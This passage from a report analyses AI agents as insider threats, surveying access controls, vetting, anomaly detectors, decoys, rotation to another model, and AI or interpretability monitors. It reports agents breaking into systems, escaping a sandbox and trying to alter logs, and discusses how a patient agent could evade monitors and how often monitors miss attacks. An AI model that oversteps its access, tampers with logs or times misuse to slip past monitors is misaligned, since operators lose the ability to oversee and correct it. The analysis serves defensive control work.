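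Access is in one respect easier to withdraw from an agent than from a person, because the operator can act on much weaker evidence. Suspending an employee on weak evidence may harm an innocent person and risks the resentment that often comes before sabotage. An operator can pause an agent on suspicion, investigate, and restart it an hour later, and the main harm is lost work. This holds as long as the operator doesn't tell the agent about the suspension beforehand.

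### A comparison with security clearances

The US government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten. In 2013, a contractor with a Secret clearance killed twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard. Police had arrested him over a shooting incident in 2010, but his next reinvestigation was still years away.

The government has since moved to continuous vetting, in which automated checks search criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance. An investigator follows up on any alert. The clearance therefore depends partly on current information, not only on a decision made years ago.

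Continuous vetting of an AI agent would need different records from those used for employees, since an agent has no debts or arrests. Useful alerts would include a model update, a new safety test result, a change in the agent's instructions, or an incident involving the same model at another company. When Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Mythos 5 had broken into a security company's database, every operator using that model learned something about its own agents, whereas an employee's arrest is almost no evidence about their coworkers.

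The comparison fails for an infiltrator who gives no cause for an alert. Continuous vetting detects changes and bad news sooner, but a strategic agent that stays the same and does nothing wrong produces neither. Against that agent, the useful part of the clearance system is the "need to know" rule, which limits even a person with the highest clearance to the secrets their job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder cited this rule as an example of least privilege.

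### Microsoft's controls

In October 2026 Microsoft announced controls for what one of its executives called the "agentic insider". *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presents them as a way to contain the risk from agents and keep adjusting their protection. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes how the controls work.

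Microsoft's software first looks for agents, because an organisation can't limit agents it doesn't know it has. The software can now recognise 60 types of agent on employees' machines, and Microsoft is extending its identity system to give each agent its own identity. Sakhnov expected in *Securing and governing the rise of autonomous agents* that companies might have more autonomous agents than human users by 2026.

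Each agent gets a risk score, which rises when its behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the agent may lose write access but keep read access. Important actions may require a person's approval, and at the highest scores the system isolates or stops the agent. Separate "Guardian Agents" investigate changes in the score and can recommend containment or apply it themselves, while people control the policy.

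The risk score depends on visible behaviour, so an agent that behaves perfectly for a year should keep a low one. The score may still help if the agent later misuses its access in many steps and the score rises before the last of them. It is unlikely to catch a single harmful release that looks like all the earlier ones. The Guardian Agents also raise the problem of the second reviewer, so an operator should find out whether they run on the same model as the agents they guard.

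Another control, Dynamic Permissions, is more useful against a patient agent. It gives an agent only the access a task requires, only while that task lasts, and never more authority than the person it works for has. This would stop a junior employee from using an agent to read the payroll. It is less effective at restraining an agent that works for the finance director, whose authority already covers everything a strategic agent might want.

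Microsoft can also run an agent inside a container, a closed-off environment, and keep the monitoring outside it so the agent can't switch it off. This follows Nadella's argument that whatever governs a model's access must sit outside the model, and that the best system lets people "trust the model the least". Microsoft sells such systems, so it benefits if customers agree. But the principle is much older than the product, and it is sound because permissions don't effectively limit an agent that can change them.

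### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

Public guidance is moving in the same direction. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents. The paper proposes a project and doesn't bind anyone. In it, NIST asks how existing standards for signing in and granting permissions could apply to agents, and how to link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. A way to make that link would have helped Hugging Face find out whose agents had attacked it.

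OWASP, a non-profit software security community, includes "identity and privilege abuse" in its list of the ten main risks of agentic applications. This risk covers agents that inherit too much access from whoever delegated a task or keep privileges from earlier work. OWASP recommends short-lived credentials limited to a task. It also extends least privilege to "least agency", meaning that operators should avoid giving agents autonomy they don't need, such as permission to act without review, just as they avoid giving them unnecessary access.

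### AgentGuardian

Writing a precise permission for every task is a lot of work. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) tried to automate it in *AGENTGUARDIAN* by learning an agent's permissions from a trial period they call staging.

During staging, users give the agent ordinary tasks while the system records its tool calls and maps their order. The system groups similar inputs and turns each group into a general rule, such as a pattern that matches certain file names. It also sets limits on, for example, the time of day and how long a task takes. After staging, the agent can make a tool call only if the call follows an order seen in staging and satisfies the rules for that tool.

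Abaev and colleagues tested the system on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support tool. For each one, they used 60 ordinary tasks for staging, then tried 40 other ordinary tasks and 10 tasks with misleading or malicious inputs.

| Application | Harmful or misleading cases caught | Ordinary tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 10 of 10 | 5 of 40 |
| IT support | 8 of 10 | 3 of 40 |
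| Both | 18 of 20 (90%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The system also flagged six ordinary tasks in which the underlying model had made something up, such as the name of a file that didn't exist. These count as failures by the agent, not as tasks the system was wrong to block. Because there were only 20 harmful cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%.

The rules need to be read closely. With ten examples, the pattern for one tool accepted any text, and it became restrictive only with 60. The paper also prints a rule that supposedly limits an agent to text files in two folders, but one of the alternatives in its pattern accepts a text file in any folder, as long as the path contains no spaces.

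Abaev and colleagues designed the system against outsiders who manipulate an agent, and they assume that nothing misleading happens during staging. They did not test it on a strategic agent, but good behaviour narrows an agent's access instead of widening it, which is an attractive feature for controlling one. An agent that only reads project files during staging can't open the payroll later.

Misuse can follow the same steps as honest work. A harmful release uses the same tools in the same order as a good one, so a system that checks tools and inputs would probably let it through. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own patterns, which can't reliably distinguish harmless free text from malicious instructions.

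### The cost, and the case for trusting a record

These controls slow agents down and make them less useful. If its error rate held in ordinary use, AgentGuardian would wrongly block about 20 tasks a day for an agent that attempts 200, and someone would have to resolve them. Half of the wrong blocks in the experiment involved unusually long inputs or processing times, so a strict system may most often block the hard tasks where help is most valuable.

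The consequences can be much larger for a developer. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts in August 2026 and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of an upcoming model's hacking ability as reasons for the decision.

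There is a good case for basing an agent's autonomy on its record, despite the risk. Ordinary errors are probably far more common than strategic misuse, and an agent's record is good evidence about them. Reviewing everything also tires reviewers, so an operator that stops checking safe routine work may get better checks on the rest. Delay can also harm people, such as a patient who waits days for a routine prescription that an AI could have renewed correctly in minutes.

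Strict rules can make an organisation less safe. Saltzer and Schroeder's principles include making protection easy to use, so that people apply it routinely. An engineer who waits an hour for each of an agent's temporary credentials may give the agent a personal password instead. The operator then loses the separate identity, the expiry date and the second approval.

How much to spend on protection depends on the chance of betrayal, which nobody knows. Suppose a betrayal would cost $10 million and a second reviewer would prevent 90% of betrayals. If the agent makes 1,000 releases a year and each review costs $200, the reviews cost $200,000 a year. Preventing betrayal justifies that cost only if the chance of betrayal is above about 2.2% a year, although reviews also catch ordinary errors. If staged releases cost $5,000 a year and would reduce the loss to $1 million, they are worth the money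 when the chance of betrayal is above about one in 1,800 a year. An operator who thinks strategic agents are very rare could reasonably let a good record replace some of the reviews but keep the staged releases.

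## Which monitoring practices carry over to AI agents?

Access controls limit what an agent can do, and monitoring is meant to find misuse within those limits. Most methods for monitoring human insiders have a workable AI counterpart, and some suit agents better than people. Searching for unusual behaviour works poorly against an agent that waits before misusing its access, because the misuse may look just like its ordinary work.

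| Practice | With people | With AI agents | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant logs | Staff can't alter the record of what they did | The record sits outside the agent's reach | The log can cover every action |
| Baselines and anomaly scores | Software compares activity with what is normal for the person or job | Software compares tool calls with what is normal for the task | A model update can change what is normal overnight |
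| Decoys | Fake files or passwords that nobody needs | The same, plus staged opportunities | An agent may open a decoy innocently or recognise a test |
| Reports by colleagues | Staff report worrying conduct | Users and other agents report it | Copies of a model may share its faults |
| Compulsory leave and job rotation | Someone else does the job for a while | An unrelated model does the work | The operator can also rerun past work |

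### Logs an agent can't edit

A dishonest administrator may be able to delete the evidence of what they did, so organisations copy logs to a separate system that the administrator can't change. That system can also add a short fingerprint to each entry, calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the next entry's fingerprint no longer matches, which reveals the edit.

Logs of AI agents' work need the same protection against tampering. In the Hugging Face incident, agents looked for ways to alter the logs of their work. The logs also have to come from the systems the agent uses, not from the agent's own account, because if an agent falsely reports that a program passed its tests, a tamper-resistant log will preserve the false report.

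An agent's log can include every instruction, tool call and result, whereas an employee's log misses what they say on the phone or read on paper. But agents can produce too many messages for people to read them all. AISI had more than 200,000 to review after its July incident, and a large company's agents could produce that many in a day, so software has to select which ones a person reads.

### Baselines and anomaly scores

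Much of this software compares new activity with a baseline, the record of what is normal. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes a typical design, in which a detector learns only from logs that contain no misuse. The detector then gives new activity an anomaly score, which is higher the less the activity resembles those logs, and analysts investigate the activity with the highest scores.

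Google has used a detector called Facade since 2018. It scores each access by how unexpected it is for that person to open that document or database (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, *Facade*, 2024). One neural network turns facts about the employee, such as their team, meetings and code reviews, into a list of numbers. Another does the same for the document, based on who has opened it recently. Training brings the two lists close together for normal access, so an engineer who opens a file that only the finance team uses gets a high score. Google had few real attacks to train on, so its developers made artificial ones by matching employees with documents that other people had opened.

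Facade doesn't cover AI agents, which have no meetings or managers. An agent's assigned task and the person who assigned it might take the place of these, but Kantchelian and colleagues consider this an open question.

One of Facade's rules would be risky for agents. The rule ignores an unusual action if several people in similar jobs do something similar at about the same time, since they probably have a business reason and it is harder to corrupt several people than one. But fifty copies of a model with the same flaw could all misuse their access in the same way, and the rule would ignore it.

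Agents' baselines may also go out of date sooner than employees' baselines. Google's researchers found that a version of Facade trained a year earlier worked about as well as a new one, despite staff changing teams. An operator can't assume that an agent's old baseline will still work after a model update, and may need to build a new one for each version.

### Results on simulated data

Real logs of insider attacks are scarce and full of private information, so many researchers test detectors on simulated logs from CERT. In the version that *Insight-LLM* (2025) uses, 1,000 fictional employees perform about 32.8 million actions, including 7,316 acts of misuse by 70 of them. Detectors often do well on such data. *Toward an Insider Threat Education Platform* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that report success rates of 84.12%, 93% and 99.15%.

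There is good reason to doubt that these detectors would do as well in a real company. *Bridging the Gap* describes how Glasser and Lindauer simulated data for a US military research programme. They had no comparable real data, so their settings were "largely ad hoc", and the simulated data was much cleaner than the real logs that the programme later used. They wrote the attacks as stories. In one, layoffs hit an employee's group, and the angry employee starts to arrive at irregular times and uploads company documents to a file-sharing site. Finding this employee is evidence that a detector can recognise the story, but not that real thieves behave this way.

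The simulated honest employees are a bigger problem. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that these employees behave too predictably, which makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in a large company. Culprits are also unusually common, at 7% of the workforce. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) adds that the data contain no workplace chat or proposed code changes, where much of a coding agent's activity would appear.

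*Chimera* (2025) tested whether detectors trained on one company's data work at another. Detectors trained on CERT's data typically flagged all the harmless activity in a newer dataset as a threat. One detector's F1 score, which combines the share of threats found with the share of alarms that are real, fell by 49.1% when the detector moved to a simulated finance company. These results show that a detector can depend heavily on the data it learned from. Both datasets are simulated, however, so the results don't show how the detectors would perform in a real business.

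### Tests in real companies

*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* describes a system that searched 16 months of real computer use for invented attacks that another team had inserted. The system detected many types of attack without advance information about which ones were there.

Google's test of Facade was larger. Fifteen employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for an unreleased device. Their activity was mixed in with that of more than 100,000 colleagues. If analysts had investigated the ten most suspicious people each day, they would have found three or four of the fifteen.

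This is a good result for so few investigations, but it means that eleven or twelve attackers would have escaped. Kantchelian and colleagues claim a false-alarm rate below 0.01%, and keeping it that low means catching fewer attackers. They also assumed that analysts would recognise every attacker they investigated. The volunteers' instructions made detection easier as well, because an insider who wants something outside their own job has to behave unusually to get it.

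### The base-rate problem

Insider-threat detectors need extremely low false-alarm rates because misuse is rare. Suppose an operator's agents complete one million sessions, and 100 of those sessions involve misuse. A detector that catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the honest sessions would raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

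Checking these alarms would take one analyst about a year at ten minutes each. The analyst would also dismiss about 100 false alarms for every real one, and could get into the habit of dismissing alarms. The table shows the effect of changing the detector's error rates.

| Misuse caught | Honest sessions wrongly flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
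| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 9% |

Cutting false alarms a hundredfold makes the detector practical, but catching every misuse barely changes the analyst's workload. At AgentGuardian's 10% error rate, a million sessions would produce about 100,000 false alarms.

The same arithmetic makes the warning signs from research on human saboteurs less useful, because they include ordinary events such as getting a new supervisor. If 5 of a company's 10,000 employees were future saboteurs, and half of the others had experienced such an event, the company would have to investigate about 5,000 people to find the five.

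One remedy is to check every alarm with a second detector. If it catches 90% of the misuse that reaches it and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the 10,100 alarms shrink to about 189, of which 89 are real. This depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms would remain.

### Why patience makes detection harder

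These calculations assume that misuse looks at least slightly unusual. If the coding agent's harmful release follows the same pattern as its honest ones, a detector that relies only on such patterns will flag both at the same rate. In the million sessions above, it would raise about 10,000 alarms and catch one of the 100 misuses.

A long record of good conduct can help a monitor, because an agent that has read only project files for a year will stand out when it opens the payroll. But if the agent's job already includes the access it wants to misuse, each honest use makes that access look more normal to the monitor. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect an employee who misuses sensitive files related to their own work. Opening the same file repeatedly also lowers the anomaly score, although the first access still scores high.

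When the volunteers' attacks were added to Facade's training data and labelled as normal, Facade could still find attacks if the data included up to 16 copies of each one. With 256 or more copies, it did worse than chance. A baseline can therefore still work if it includes a little undetected misuse, but it becomes useless if the misuse is routine.

An agent may also misuse its access through a single release that it is authorised to make. Even a correct alarm may then come too late, unless the monitor can hold the release until someone has checked it.

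An operator can at least avoid the trust trap, because software can apply the same alarm threshold to an agent on its first day and after a thousand tasks without incident.

### Decoys

Security teams sometimes plant a fake file or password that no honest employee has reason to use. A decoy doesn't depend on a baseline, so a long period of good behaviour doesn't weaken it. It should also cause few false alarms. Suppose that, in the same million sessions, 20% of misuses involve the decoy and one honest session in 100,000 touches it by accident. The operator would get about 30 alarms, 20 of them real.

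Some AI agents would probably fall for decoys. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that other organisations had left exposed, and a planted credential would have looked much the same.

However, the alarm needs a different trigger for agents. An employee who opens a fake file called "executive passwords" looks suspicious, but an agent may open it because someone asked for a search of the whole folder. Trying to log in with a password from the file is much stronger evidence of misuse. Decoys are also useful against hijacked agents, since an attacker looking for valuable access may try the password too.

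A patient agent is less likely to try a decoy password. If it wants to misuse its power to release software, it doesn't need a stray password. A decoy has to resemble what the agent wants, and the operator doesn't know what that is.

Developers use a related method called a honeypot, a staged situation that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, found disagreement about whether evidence from honeypots is meaningful. Evaluation awareness is a large part of the difficulty, since an agent that behaves well may simply have recognised the test. An agent that misbehaves has still revealed something important.

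### Reports by colleagues

People often notice what software misses. A student discovered the harmful code from AISI's July test, and an engineer investigating slow logins found the XZ backdoor. Gelman and colleagues cite research on employees as "sensors", in which trained observers helped detect insider threats.

Colleagues will notice fewer warning signs in an AI agent than in a person, because many of the signs on the critical path, such as arguments and missed work, have no close counterpart in agents. Users can still report strange results, and the person who receives an agent's work every day may be the first to notice a change.

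Other agents could also report misconduct, and they can read much more of each other's work than people can. But they may be unreliable informants, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident often accepted what their peers told them, and an agent observing a copy of itself may share the copy's faults.

An agent may also report something to the wrong person, as GPT-5.5 arguably did when it warned the failing startup's investors. An operator that wants agents to report misconduct should tell them whom to contact, preferably a security team that neither the agents nor their immediate user controls.

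### Compulsory leave for an agent

Many banks require staff in sensitive jobs to take one or two consecutive weeks off each year. Some frauds, such as moving money between accounts to hide a shortfall, need constant attention, and a replacement may discover what the absent employee was covering up. Job rotation works the same way, except that the replacement stays.

An operator can replicate mandatory leave for AI agents by temporarily handing their work to an unrelated model. For the coding agent, this might involve four steps.

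1. The operator suspends the agent's account, its saved memory and any tasks it has scheduled.
2. A model from another developer takes over, with instructions that people wrote. It doesn't use the first agent's notes, which might pass on a false account or a hidden aim.
3. Engineers look for anything that breaks or can't be explained, such as a test that suddenly fails or an account that nobody remembers creating.
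4. The operator resolves these problems before the first agent returns.

Unlike sending an employee on leave, checking an agent against a second model doesn't require the operator to stop the work. The operator can give the second model copies of last month's tasks in a test environment and compare the results. Two weeks' work is only about 4% of a year's, so the cost may be reasonable for agents with valuable access. Someone has to sort through the differences, many of which will be harmless because two models rarely write the same code.

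There seems to be no published trial of compulsory leave for AI agents. Leave should work best when an agent already has something to hide. The XZ attacker made changes in 2023 that prepared for the backdoor, and another maintainer who took over for a month might have questioned them. An agent that is still waiting to misuse its access and has hidden nothing would pass this check.

### Using AI to monitor AI

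A baseline shows only whether an agent's release resembles earlier ones, but another AI model can read the code and judge whether it is harmful. Taylor and colleagues report that such monitoring is now common alongside ordinary security software. The monitor may read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both.

AISI tested a retired monitor built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in November 2026. The monitor read the full record of an agent doing 30 cloud-computing tasks, including the agent's reasoning. The researchers had also given the agent a harmful task to complete in secret. The monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests, and up to 23% when the researchers had prepared the attacks better, according to *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

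The same monitor could miss two of 1,000 harmful actions or 230, depending on who chose the attacks. The higher figure is probably the better guide to a strategic agent, which also chooses when to act. But researchers prepared those attacks, and an agent acting alone might not prepare them as well. An operator also needs to know how often the monitor flags harmless actions, since a monitor that flagged everything would miss nothing.

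AISI has had to balance these two kinds of error in another monitor, which looks for models that cheat in tests. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by using examples of cheating that people had found. They treat its counts as lower bounds.

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, uses AI to screen the nearly 10,000 code changes that people and programs propose each week. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes an attack on the company by an outside AI agent in February 2026. The screening system raised an alarm about half a minute after the agent submitted a malicious change. Eighteen minutes later the agent tried again. This time its code ran 15 seconds after submission, and limited permissions, rather than the alarm, prevented serious damage.

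One success against a conspicuous outsider is little evidence of how the system would handle a trusted contributor. The case is better evidence about speed, because an agent can finish before a person opens the alert.

### How quickly do companies notice?

In October 2026 the security company Trellix published a survey of 600 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Pogorelec reports that they said it takes about seven hours on average to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. An agent that does 200 tasks a day would complete about 125 in those 15 hours.

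Trellix sells security products, so it benefits if these figures alarm people. The figures are also respondents' estimates, so they leave out incidents the respondents never noticed. Incidents can go unnoticed for weeks. For example, the XZ backdoor was in a public release for 33 days before anyone reported it.

Respondents attributed 28% of incidents to AI or other autonomous systems, 43% to careless people and 29% to people who deliberately abused their access. Privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring were the most common barrier to detection, mentioned by 46%. Although an AI agent has no privacy of its own, these limits still apply to monitoring it because its logs may contain employees' emails and customers' records.

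After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it now monitors tests as they run and controls internet access more tightly.

### Written reasoning and internal activity

A monitor that sees only actions can't find anything wrong with a strategic agent until it misuses its access. The agent's written reasoning and internal activity could reveal its plan before then. Employers have no comparable evidence of what an employee is thinking.

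Written reasoning has already proved useful in the Hugging Face incident, where the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, which helped METR work out their aims. In May 2026 AISI concluded that existing ways of overseeing AI largely work well for today's systems. It also identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and warned that some of this decline might go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

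By December, AISI had found that several of these properties were weakening, and it doesn't think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet. The developers' own tests also suggest these properties are weakening. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

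Experts disagree about how much this matters. Some think that monitoring actions, with safeguards that can block them, will be enough to prevent harm, since an agent can't do damage without acting. This argument is fairly strong for obviously dangerous actions, such as deleting a customer database. It is weaker for a software release with a subtle flaw, where only the reason for the flaw might distinguish sabotage from a mistake.

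Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies models' internal workings and has shifted its priorities towards this problem. It has made progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. In principle, such a monitor could detect a plan that the model never wrote down. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

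Monitors of internal activity will also be hard to test on patient agents, since researchers have no real ones to study and can only train models to imitate them. The base-rate problem applies to these monitors too. If one wrongly flagged 1% of honest sessions, it would produce 10,000 false alarms per million honest sessions, as would any other detector with that error rate.

Most operators can't run such a monitor themselves, because developers of closed commercial models keep the models' internal activity private. A company that rents its coding agent can keep the logs, plant the decoys and use an unrelated model to review the work, but it has to rely on the developer to monitor the agent's internal activity.
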